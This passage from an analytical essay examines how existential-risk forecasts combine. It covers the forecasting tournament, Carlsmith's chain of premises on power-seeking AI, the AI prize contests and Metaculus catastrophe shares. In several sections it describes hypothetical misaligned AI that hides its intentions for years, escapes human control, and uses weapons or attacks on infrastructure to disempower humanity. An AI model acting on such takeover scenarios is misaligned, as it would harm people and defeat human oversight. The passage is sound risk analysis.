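| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| *Sum of the parts* | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| *Total if independent* | 7.8% | 0.47% |
| *Total forecast directly* | 9.05% | 1% |

The direct forecast for catastrophe is 1.07 percentage points above the sum of the forecasts for each listed cause. The direct forecast for extinction is more than twice the corresponding sum, so the listed causes don't account for over half of it.

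If one person had given all these answers, they must expect some catastrophes that the list omits, because the total for the listed risks cannot exceed their sum. These could involve unforeseen technologies, or combinations of disasters that no single question covers. Overlap between the listed risks could not explain the gap, since it only lowers the total. For example, if a quarter of the AI risk came from AI-started nuclear wars that both questions count, the chance of at least one listed catastrophe would be at most 7.4%, which is further below 9.05%.

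But these are medians across many people and, as with the 2008 conference survey, they need not add up. Suppose three forecasters agree that three risks exclude one another, but disagree about which is largest:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| B | 1% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 6% | 8% |
| *Median* | 1% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

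The medians of the parts sum to 3%, although every forecaster gives a total of 8%. The medians can also sum to more than the total. If each forecaster instead gives 5% to two of the risks and zero to the third, and each picks a different risk to put at zero, every total is 10% but the medians sum to 15%. In both examples, each forecaster's beliefs are consistent, and all the forecasters hold the same view of how the risks interact.

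These discrepancies arise because forecasters disagree about which risk is largest. If forecasters ranked in the same order on every risk, so that the person most worried about AI was also the most worried about nuclear war, the same person would be the median forecaster each time and the medians would add up exactly. In the tournament, forecasters who gave higher probabilities for one risk did tend to give higher probabilities for the others, which suggests that using medians may not fully explain a gap as large as the one for extinction. Unlisted causes probably account for some of it. The pathogen figures are also harder to compare with the rest, because they come from a later survey that not everyone answered.

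Individual answers would be more informative. An analyst could compare each person's total with the sum of their estimates for the separate causes. A total below the sum would suggest that the person saw some overlap. But the comparison would be hard to interpret, because someone who saw a large overlap might also expect catastrophes from unlisted causes, which would raise the total and offset the overlap.

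The type of outcome matters more than any of these adjustments. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast implies that roughly one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in fifty nuclear ones. The teams that argued for low extinction risk pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt them down.

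Superforecasters and Ord roughly agree on the ratio between nuclear and natural risks, though not on their size. Hadshar says the same is true of AI, but Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is only five times theirs. Ord also rates engineered pathogens as 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas superforecasters put the extinction risk from nuclear weapons at seven times the risk from engineered pathogens. Part of the difference may come from Ord's broader definition of catastrophe, which includes a collapse that leaves survivors.

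### The experts' forecasts

The experts were much more worried, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it. For the separate causes, the expert figures here come only from specialists in that cause:

| Forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
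| Any catastrophe | 9.05% | 20% | 2.2 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Any extinction | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The institute found that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Measured as ratios, their disagreements about extinction from the two causes are almost equally large. The claim that the two groups disagree mainly about AI therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

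Adding up the experts' figures for each cause would be a mistake, because AI specialists supplied the AI figure and nuclear specialists supplied the nuclear one. The sum would combine estimates from different people, each of whom may have chosen their field because they thought it especially dangerous. The median total of 6% for extinction is not what either group would get by adding up its own answers.

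Although they disagreed about the size of the risk, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers. But in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk when asked to allocate $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything. Hadshar suggests that they saw work on AI as underfunded, which is a reason to depart from Ord's rule of allocating resources in proportion to risk.

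### Why forecasts that rise together do not link the events

People who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes these correlations as strong. As the earlier example of two forecasters showed, estimates can be correlated even if no one thinks the risks themselves are connected.

General pessimism or shared reading could produce the correlation. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where existential risk is a common subject, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some forecasters may instead have believed that the risks share a cause. For example, expecting a great-power war, or expecting peace, would be a reason to raise or lower every estimate together. Only this last explanation involves a link between the events, and the correlation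 alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

The correlation still matters to a reader who is unsure which group to believe. Suppose the reader gives equal weight to the experts and the superforecasters, and assumes that one group is right about everything. The reader's estimate for nuclear extinction is then 0.31%, the average of the experts' 0.55% and the superforecasters' 0.074%. Now suppose that AI causes a catastrophe. The experts gave this a 12% probability and the superforecasters 2.13%, so the reader should become 85% confident in the experts. The reader's estimate for nuclear extinction then rises to 0.48%, even if neither group thinks that an AI catastrophe makes nuclear war more likely.

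The tournament did not ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe if a nuclear war happens first and the chance if it does not. Without them, its figures cannot show whether forecasters thought the catastrophes were linked. Forecasters did discuss interactions in their written arguments. One team suggested that war or sabotage could delay advanced AI by destroying the data centres it depends on. Another argued that AI might make a nuclear first strike easier, harder or neither, and that it could help to design both bioweapons and the countermeasures to them. Forecasters may have allowed for these effects in their figures for AI or nuclear risk, but the size of any allowance is unknown. The institute later studied one such link directly by asking how AI changes the risk of epidemics.

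### Forecasts conditional on advanced AI

The institute did ask some conditional questions in its survey after the tournament. These were about the arrival of advanced AI, so they broke the risk into steps rather than linking one catastrophe to another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world to a comparable degree. Transformative AI counted as having arrived if world economic output in one year exceeded its previous annual record by more than 15%. The table gives the medians for the 78 superforecasters and the 21 to 23 AI experts who answered.

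| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts of AI extinction when they assumed AGI or transformative AI by 2070. On this reading, much of their optimism comes from doubt that advanced AI will arrive in time to do harm. The conditional figures even imply a limit on how likely they thought it was. The chance of extinction must be at least as large as the chance that AGI arrives and extinction follows:

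P(extinction) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction given AGI by 2070)

A single forecaster with the superforecasters' figures could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5% (0.225 / 1). One with the AI experts' figures could give it at most about 33% (2 / 6). These limits are only rough because the figures are again medians.

However, the two questions differ in more than the condition. The original question was about extinction caused by AI. In the later one, as Hadshar quotes it, respondents had to assume that AGI had arrived and then estimate the probability of human extinction, with no cause specified. Respondents who read it literally would include extinction from nuclear war, pandemics and any other cause.

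In the main tournament, the median estimate for extinction from any cause was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The medians given AGI were also 1% and 6%. If respondents took the question literally, AGI would seem to make no difference to their estimates of overall risk. This reading is no more certain than Hadshar's, because the samples were not identical and many people probably assumed the AGI question was about AI risk. But the wording leaves the size of the increase in doubt.

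A literal reading would also have made the question more useful for studying interactions. Total extinction risk given AGI reflects the harm from misaligned AI, any increase in nuclear and biological risk that AI causes, and any reduction in risk that aligned AI causes. If the institute had asked the same people for total risk with and without AGI, the difference would have shown the net effect those people expected AGI to have.

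### How far to trust the figures

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions that nobody could settle for decades. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

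A belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable could also explain the first finding, since someone who held it would give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. The second finding is harder to explain that way, though people of all opinions tend to assume that others share their views.

Two reviewers assessed the institute's original working paper in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison by the AI model Claude of the working paper and the journal article, lists their main criticisms: that the study did not estimate measures of dependence, that its confidence intervals did not properly capture uncertainty, and that its methods of combining forecasts were inappropriate. According to the comparison, the journal article made no changes on these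 points. The criticism about dependence matters most for anyone combining the risks, but the list does not specify whether the reviewers meant dependence between the forecasts or between the catastrophes.

The confidence interval for the superforecasters' total extinction risk describes how much the median might change with a different sample of superforecasters. Its upper end is only about twice its lower end, so the figure looks far more certain than Ord's, which he warned could be off by a factor of three. But if the superforecasters all shared the same mistaken assumption, the interval would be narrow and wrong. Their individual answers varied much more. Some forecasters gave a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence could change if they really held it. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found 7 such answers out of 163 for AI extinction and 10 out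 of 161 for nuclear extinction.

The reviewers also asked whether earlier estimates had influenced the forecasts. The institute showed participants a list of such estimates with each question. For nuclear war, the list included a 10% chance of a billion deaths and estimates of extinction or existential risk from 0.005% to 1%. For AI, a commenter on Hadshar's post counted seven estimates, four of them exactly 5%. If participants adjusted their answers toward these numbers, the comparison between AI and nuclear risk partly reflects which estimates happened to be on each list.

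Estimates of small probabilities are particularly sensitive to how the question is presented. In a separate survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. One of the institute's employees expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change the public's estimate by a factor of several hundred, far more than any correction for overlap between the risks.

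About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts also dropped out before the end, so those who stayed may have been unusual. Some participants later complained of careless answers, including forecasts that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Using medians reduces the effect of a few careless answers, but it cannot correct for experts who differed from their colleagues from the start.

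Participants made all their forecasts in 2022 and stopped updating them on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had performed about equally well overall. That gives little reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions about 2030 should show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

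Faster progress than the forecasters expected in 2022 could considerably raise their estimates of the risk from AI, even though it would not by itself make advanced AI more dangerous once it arrives. If the conditional answers are read as forecasts of AI extinction, a superforecaster who came to think AGI by 2070 was 80% likely would have to put the risk by 2100 at 0.8% or more, up from 0.225%. An AI expert who came to the same view would have to put it at 4.8% or more, up from 2%.

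## Carlsmith's chain of premises and the AI prize contests

The tournament's conditional questions split the risk from AI into two steps, the arrival of advanced AI and what follows. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already split it into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it is that, by 2070, people will lose control of AI systems and those systems will permanently take power from humanity.

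Carlsmith's premises concern systems he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith worries about systems whose flawed objectives lead them to seek power in ways nobody intended.

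| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that would not seek power is much harder than building ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
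| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but he announced only the new total, so readers cannot tell which premises he revised. Modest changes would have been enough, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the product from 5.1% to 12.0%.

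### Where another catastrophe could enter the chain

None of the six premises is about war, pandemics or any other hazard, so each probability must be an average over futures with and without them. But Carlsmith mentions other hazards in his reasoning, and they could affect every step.

Carlsmith expects people to be able to build such systems eventually "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". A nuclear war that destroyed chip factories would lower the probability of premise 1. Rivalry between states could raise the probability of premise 2, because a planning system with military skills would be worth more to a government that expected to fight.

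Premises 3 and 4 depend on how much risk people will accept in order to use a system. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans, which will work for food and entertainment but would seize power if they saw a chance. If a new pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, there would be strong pressure to let them. He expects the same pressure to use AI when pandemics are raging or rival nations are gaining power. A disaster far too small to end humanity could thus raise the risk from AI by making people less careful.

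In premise 5, other hazards appear as weapons. Carlsmith lists biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the ways a misaligned system could coerce or destroy people, along with attacks on food, water and energy. He points out that such a system might have no "return address" for retaliation and that pathogens would not harm it. He also thinks misaligned systems might behave well for years, because an open bid for power would probably fail, and then make one after other misaligned systems had disrupted civilisation. A war or a severe pandemic could presumably give them the same opportunity.

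Premise 6 depends on humanity's prospects at the time of an AI takeover. If an earlier catastrophe had already ruined them, the takeover would destroy little more, and most attribution rules would assign the loss to the earlier catastrophe.

With only one probability for each premise, effects like these can cancel out unseen. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war before 2070. The war would make APS systems less likely to be possible by then, but would also make governments more reckless with any they had:

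| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: APS systems are possible | 70% | 45% |
| Premise 4: power-seeking does great damage | 60% | 85% |
| Catastrophe by 2070 | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Catastrophe by 2070, if APS systems are possible | 7.3% | 10.3% |

The other premises keep their original values. In this example, war greatly changes both how likely dangerous AI is to arrive and how dangerous it would be. These effects barely show in the overall risk, which is 5.0%, almost exactly Carlsmith's figure.

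### The contests and their question

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its views about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, gave his own probabilities as the fund's starting position. On the main question about risk, he estimated a 15% chance that humanity will go extinct, or drastically curtail its future potential, because of loss of control of AGI, given that someone develops AGI by 2070.

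An analysis that moved this figure to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The fund offered similar prizes for changing his estimates of when AGI would arrive, which were 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, and smaller ones for analyses that informed the fund without moving its views so far. A panel of superforecasters would review some entries independently, in case the fund was reluctant to admit a mistake. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the deadline, and Beckstead, who had left by then, wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

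Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith had written his report, ran a successor to the earlier contest. It planned to divide $225,000 among six winning essays and to accept work begun for the earlier contest (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It asked entrants about the arrival of AGI by 2043 and about existential catastrophe from loss of control, again given AGI by 2070. Because AGI is hard to define, it also invited entries about related milestones.

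Beckstead thought that Carlsmith's probabilities were reasonable, but that the total was perhaps somewhat low. Carlsmith's 5% is closer to the contest's 15% than it looks, because it includes the chance that the technology never arrives. Dividing his total by the probability of premise 1 removes that chance and gives 7.9%, or more than 15% with his revised total if the probability of premise 1 stayed the same. The comparison is still rough, because APS systems need not match humans at every job, and because Carlsmith counts only catastrophes by 2070, whereas the contest set no deadline.

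The condition excludes every future in which war, collapse or anything else prevents AGI before 2070. An analyst would have to multiply the 15% by the probability of AGI by 2070 before putting it in a table like Ord's. Beckstead gives AGI a 60% chance by 2100 and describes his forecast as sloping downward, with about twice as much probability per year at the start as in 2100. That implies roughly a 41% chance of AGI by 2070, so the unconditional risk from AGI developed by then is about 6%.

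The condition can also change whether another catastrophe appears to raise or lower AI risk. In the example above, war slightly lowers the risk Carlsmith estimates but raises the conditional risk used in the contests. Both results are correct. A funder deciding whether to prevent wars needs the effect on Carlsmith's risk, while someone preparing for AGI that they expect to arrive anyway needs the effect on the conditional risk. The condition is also evidence about whether a war happens. In the example, learning that APS systems are possible by 2070 lowers the probability of war from 20% to 14%, because war would have made them less likely.

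The phrase "loss of control" narrows the question further. A catastrophe would count if a misaligned system released a pathogen to take control, but not if a terrorist used an obedient AI system to design one, or if two governments fought a ruinous war with AI weapons that worked as intended. The Future Fund listed concentration of power, in which people misuse advanced AI to dominate others, as a separate concern. The question also excludes benefits, so the answer would not change if an aligned AGI prevented a nuclear war.

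The Future Fund defined AGI much as the tournament had, but also counted any AI that caused human extinction. A fairly simple military system that started an extinction-level nuclear war would therefore count as AGI, and the judges would have to decide whether its operators had lost control of it or had just used it badly.

### The Analytica model

A group of modellers built an interactive model of Carlsmith's premises in Analytica, a program that links variables in diagrams. Users set a probability for each premise with a slider and see the running product. They can also load the answers of reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median overall probability was about 9%, but their estimates varied widely.

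Multiplying one reviewer's six conditional answers allows for dependence between the premises. But another mode of the model fits a separate probability distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise, which loses information about who gave which answers. A reviewer who doubted that alignment was hard may also have doubted that misaligned systems could take over, and the fitted distributions do not link the two doubts.

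For one selection of reviewers, the resulting curve gives a 50% chance that the total probability is below 1% and a 10% chance that it is above 15%. The modellers interpret these figures as the chances that an expert would reach such totals. But if the model samples a probability for each of the six premises separately, the figures describe imaginary experts assembled from several people's answers.

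Users of the model can give weight to broader arguments as well as the chain of premises, such as the worry that humanity could lose its place as the most powerful species. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested weighting such arguments equally with the chain, because detailed predictions about the distant future often fail for reasons nobody foresaw.

The chain contains no variable for war, pandemics or other non-AI catastrophes. A user who expects a war to delay AI has to lower the first slider by hand, then work out how the war would affect the other five. The workshop participants found premise 4 difficult even without that complication. Its probability has to cover futures in which people already use aligned systems for defence, others in which earlier accidents have led to strict controls, and others in which a misaligned system takes over with almost no warning.

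They also identified catastrophes that the chain does not cover. Rapid technological or social change might end in disaster without any system seeking power. An AI system with advanced scientific skills but little understanding of the world might design and release a bioweapon. Carlsmith's premises exclude such a system because it lacks strategic awareness, although it could be easier to build than one that has it.

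### Mixing the answers of different forecasters

A health economist entered the Future Fund contest with an analysis that put the risk at 1.6%, low enough for the largest prize. The economist surveyed 42 readers of online forums about AI risk. The economist assumed that AGI would be built, as the contest did, and so replaced premise 1 with a step requiring that nobody deliberately tell an AGI to do something that leads to human extinction. Multiplying the average answers to the six steps, however, gave 18.7%, close to Beckstead's 15%.

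The economist then used a method from research on why humanity has seen no alien civilisations. A computer built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by multiplying one respondent's answer to the first step by another's answer to the second, and so on. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more.

Low answers have a disproportionate effect when probabilities are multiplied. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding another step at 100% leaves the result unchanged. The economist concluded that people overestimate AI risk because they expect high and low answers to cancel out.

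But the method treats answers to different steps as independent, which can greatly change the result. Suppose one respondent gives each of the six steps a 10% probability and another gives each step 99%. Their own totals are 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the average total falls to 2.6%, because it rarely picks the high answer for all six.

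The survey showed a milder version of the same effect. The average total was about 17.3% when the economist kept each person's answers together, compared with 9.65% for the mixed forecasts. The economist called this the strongest argument against the method, but found only limited correlation between the answers and doubted that it would overturn the main result. Correlation between forecasters matters much more here than in a list of causes, where it changed the total by only 0.06 percentage points in the earlier two-forecaster example.

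The six steps don't include war or pandemics. The step about deliberate orders covers one other catastrophe, people using AGI to wipe out humanity, but only to exclude it. If people would do this in a fifth of futures, the step multiplies the estimate of misalignment risk by 80%. This lowers the estimate but doesn't make humanity safer, because it only assigns those futures to a different cause.

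### The dispute over the average

The 1.6% also depends on how the economist averaged the 5,000 forecasts. The economist used the geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability. An ordinary average gives 9.65%, which is within the 7% to 35% range where there was no prize for changing the estimate.

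The argument for this method is that it often works well for combining forecasts from people who are equally well informed. It is also sensitive to the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which barely changes an ordinary average. Critics replied that the economist was describing possible worlds with different levels of risk, so the laws of probability require an ordinary average weighted by how likely each world is.

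Suppose the probability of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall probability of winning is then 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth taking, with an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of only 9%, which would wrongly imply an expected loss of $11.

The economist's results show the problem. If there is a 5% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so the total cannot be 1.6%. The 1.6% figure might still be a reasonable summary of what the respondents believe, but it is not the probability the contest asked for. It is also sensitive to a few respondents, and rose to about 7% after the economist removed extreme answers, including the lowest tenth.

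The economist slightly preferred the geometric mean but cared more about the spread of the results. If a house has either safe wiring or very dangerous wiring, its owner should find out which before buying insurance against the average risk. That is good advice when there is a fact to discover, but a survey of probabilities cannot show whether there is one. One person might answer 50% because they think we live in one of two kinds of world, one where alignment is very easy or one where it is almost impossible. Another might give the same answer because they think everything depends on choices nobody has made yet.

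### A network in place of the chain

Another entrant, a specialist in reasoning under uncertainty, replaced the chain with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each effect has a table that lists its probability for every combination of its causes. The network starts from five conditions, with these central estimates for 2070:

| Condition | Probability |
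|---|---|
| Building AGI is feasible and affordable | 65% |
| There is a workable design | 65% |
| Developers cannot recognise the system's dangerous features | 50% |
| Users do not understand the setting well enough to notice misuse or misalignment | 40% |
| The setting gives the system the means to cause an existential catastrophe | 20% |

A workable design and the users' understanding both affect whether the system has misaligned goals and whether it can escape human control. The central estimates give each of these dangers a 44% probability. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 20%, but the network gives 31% because neither can occur without a workable design. A chain can reach the same answer if the forecaster correctly estimates the probability of the second danger given the first, but the network also shows why the two go together.

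In the network, the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI by 2070 is 1.7%, and the chance that someone has built AGI by then is 32%. Dividing the first by the second gives a 5.3% risk given AGI, which is below the contest's lower threshold of 7%. The corresponding figure for 2100 is 11.2%. Neither figure exactly matches the contest's question, because the 2070 figure omits later catastrophes from AGI built by 2070, and the 2100 figure includes AGI built after 2070.

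Non-AI disasters do appear in the reasoning behind the table's final condition. The entrant suggests that shocks could lead countries to separate their systems, as when governments close borders during outbreaks or protect their own supplies during food crises. A misaligned AGI would then have fewer connected systems to exploit, so a pandemic could lower the risk from AI. Carlsmith's example of the vaccine-designing chimpanzees suggests that a pandemic could instead raise it. But the network has no separate condition for a pandemic, so any effect is included in the 20% estimate and can't be seen separately. The risk by 2070 is proportional to that estimate, so replacing 20% with 50% would raise the risk from 1.7% to 4.2%.

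War would be easier to add to the network than to a chain. An analyst could add it as a condition, with arrows to the feasibility of AGI, the incentive to use AGI and the means available to AGI. But this would require many extra estimates, and there is little evidence for most of them. Each new true-or-false cause doubles the number of rows in an effect's table, so adding war to the four existing causes of the incentive to use AGI would increase that table from 16 rows to 32.

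One existing row shows why the effort might be worthwhile. If developers recognise that an AGI is misaligned and that they cannot control it, the entrant gives only a 1% chance of a strong incentive to build and use it. That is plausible in peacetime, but a government losing a war might decide differently. Raising this one estimate to 40% would make the risk by 2070 about two-fifths higher.

### Objections to multiplying a chain

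Carlsmith recognised two reasons why long chains of premises may give answers that are too low, even when every premise belongs there. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may not raise the probabilities of later ones enough. They are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each additional premise tends to lower the product. Critics of the health economist's entry illustrated the second problem by showing that six probabilities drawn at random between 10% and 90% have an average product of 1.6%, so a low final probability can result from the number of steps alone.

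Carlsmith responded by restating his argument with fewer premises and checking that his probabilities agreed. He also restated it in positive terms, asking how humanity might come through safely. He pointed out that shortening a chain can hide necessary conditions, and that a bias in one method does not make another method better. The health economist also tried a shorter, four-step version, which made extremely low totals rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. This is some reassurance about the number of steps, although shortening the chain cannot correct answers that were too low to begin with.

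A different objection is that disaster could also happen in ways the premises don't cover. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. People might build dangerous systems out of curiosity rather than strong incentives, or release one by accident even if deploying it looked unattractive. Systems that do not meet his definition of APS might also seek power. Still, he says he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false. He evidently thinks that most of the risk comes from the scenario his premises describe.

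The health economist argued that people who see many routes to catastrophe should publish a model of them with probabilities, because whether a catastrophe needs several conditions is an empirical question. That is fair, but the lack of a rival model is weak evidence for the chain, because routes that overlap and affect one another are harder to quantify than a list of steps. One critic proposed building several models with different structures and averaging their results, weighted by how plausible each structure seems. Participants in the Analytica workshop took a similar view. They thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, but that one in which survival requires many things to go right would be biased towards pessimism.

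Extra routes to catastrophe matter especially for interactions with other hazards, because even a weak AI system can be dangerous when a pathogen or a nuclear arsenal does the damage. If such routes carried a 3% risk by 2070, independent of Carlsmith's 5.1%, the total would be 8.0%. Two other contest entries went beyond the single chain. One mapped all catastrophes involving AI as a tree of scenarios, and the other estimated the chance that events such as wars would derail AGI.

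## A scenario tree for all catastrophes involving AI, built on Metaculus forecasts

A May 2023 entry to the Open Philanthropy contest mapped AI catastrophes as a tree, starting with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where members of the public make predictions and build a track record. The entrants took the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, divided it among sixteen kinds of future, and estimated how often each would involve loss of control and how often humanity would never recover.

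The scenario tree gives a 5.7% risk of existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070, and a 6.0% risk from AI that people still control, through routes such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. Carlsmith's chain leaves out these routes, and the contest's question excluded them.

### The Ragnarök questions

Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked Metaculus forecasters whether humanity would shrink by at least a tenth within any five years. This question heads the Ragnarök series. A second group of questions is about what caused the catastrophe, given that one has happened, with one question each for AI, nuclear war, bioengineering, natural pandemics, climate change or geoengineering, nanotechnology and "other risks". Most causes also have a question about whether a catastrophe of that kind would kill at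 least 95% of humanity.

Multiplying the answers gives the risk from each cause:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe)

In February 2021, Metaculus published a table calculated this way from 1,820 predictions. *A Global Catastrophe This Century* (Tamay, 2022) reported an 18% chance of catastrophe and a 3.7% chance of near or complete extinction, with AI responsible for 70% of the latter.

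The tournament had asked for the probability of each cause separately. But in the Ragnarök series, AI's share can rise only if other shares fall, so a forecaster who becomes more worried about AI has to revise both the total risk and AI's share. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk and everything else carries 20%, with no overlap. The total is 30% and AI's share is a third. If the AI risk doubles, the total should rise to 40% and the share to a half. A forecaster who updates only the share gets an AI risk of 15% instead of 20%, and seems to think that the risk from other hazards has fallen from 20% to 15%.

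### Why the shares exceed 100%

If each catastrophe has one main cause, the shares should sum to 100%, because "other risks" covers whatever the list does not name. The AI question's terms fit this reading. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post comparing forecasts from two websites, quotes them as requiring a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)".

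The shares in one archived set sum to 132%. Six causes alone total 105%, and bioengineering adds 27 points. The set probably dates from late 2024, when Tamay's questions on AI and bioengineering stood at 35% and 27%.

| Cause, given a catastrophe | Archived set | Rescaled to 100% | Later copies | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 34% | 25.8% | 25% | 468 |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 22.7% | 22% | 272 |
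| Bioengineering | 27% | 20.5% | 27% | 219 |
| Other risks | 21% | 15.9% | 20.6% | 33 |
| Natural pandemics | 11% | 8.3% | 9% | 77 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% | 4.5% | 10% | 283 |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 2.3% | 2% | 183 |
| *Sum* | 132% | 100% | 115.6% | |

The later copies have different dates, and the bioengineering figure is still the one from 2024. If it has since fallen to 23%, the sum is about 112%.

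One possible reason for the excess is that nobody had to make the seven answers agree, since over 400 people answered the AI question and only 33 answered the one about other risks. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the series author's summary of the results, warned that Metaculus forecasts on related questions can be inconsistent for this reason.

The use of medians, which need not sum to 100%, is a less likely explanation for the excess. Means would sum to exactly 100% if the same people answered every question and each person's shares summed to 100%. But for the two causes where they can be compared, the means were higher than the medians, at 40.2% versus 35% on Tamay's AI question and 29.4% versus 27% on the bioengineering one. Replacing those medians with means would increase the excess.

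Some of the 32-point excess may not be a mistake. Another commenter on the summary post pointed out that two catastrophes could happen before 2100, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. Both causes might then count. If the seven causes were independent and together had a one-in-three chance of producing at least one catastrophe, their shares would sum to about 117%, which would explain roughly half of the excess.

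Forecasters may also have counted mixed cases twice, such as AI launching nuclear missiles or designing a pathogen. One reader noticed that the shares summed to 150% and suspected that AI overlapped with nuclear war and biology in this way. The sum alone cannot show how large the overlap is, because nobody asked the forecasters which scenarios they had in mind.

### Rescaling the shares

The simplest way to rescale the shares is to divide each by their sum. In the archived set, this lowers AI's share from 34% to 25.8% and keeps the ratios between causes unchanged. This is reasonable if forecasters overstated every cause in the same proportion, but not if the excess over 100% comes from overlaps between particular causes.

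Suppose the whole 32-point excess consists of catastrophes that forecasters counted both under AI and under nuclear war or bioengineering. Attributing them to AI keeps AI's share at 34% and cuts the combined share of nuclear war and bioengineering from 57% to 25%. Attributing them to the weapon instead cuts AI's share to 2%. If the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is one in three, AI risk is about 11% under the first attribution, 0.7% under the second, and 9% under proportional rescaling. The first attribution suits a reader who wants to know how dangerous misaligned AI is, and the second suits someone deciding how much nuclear disarmament could achieve.

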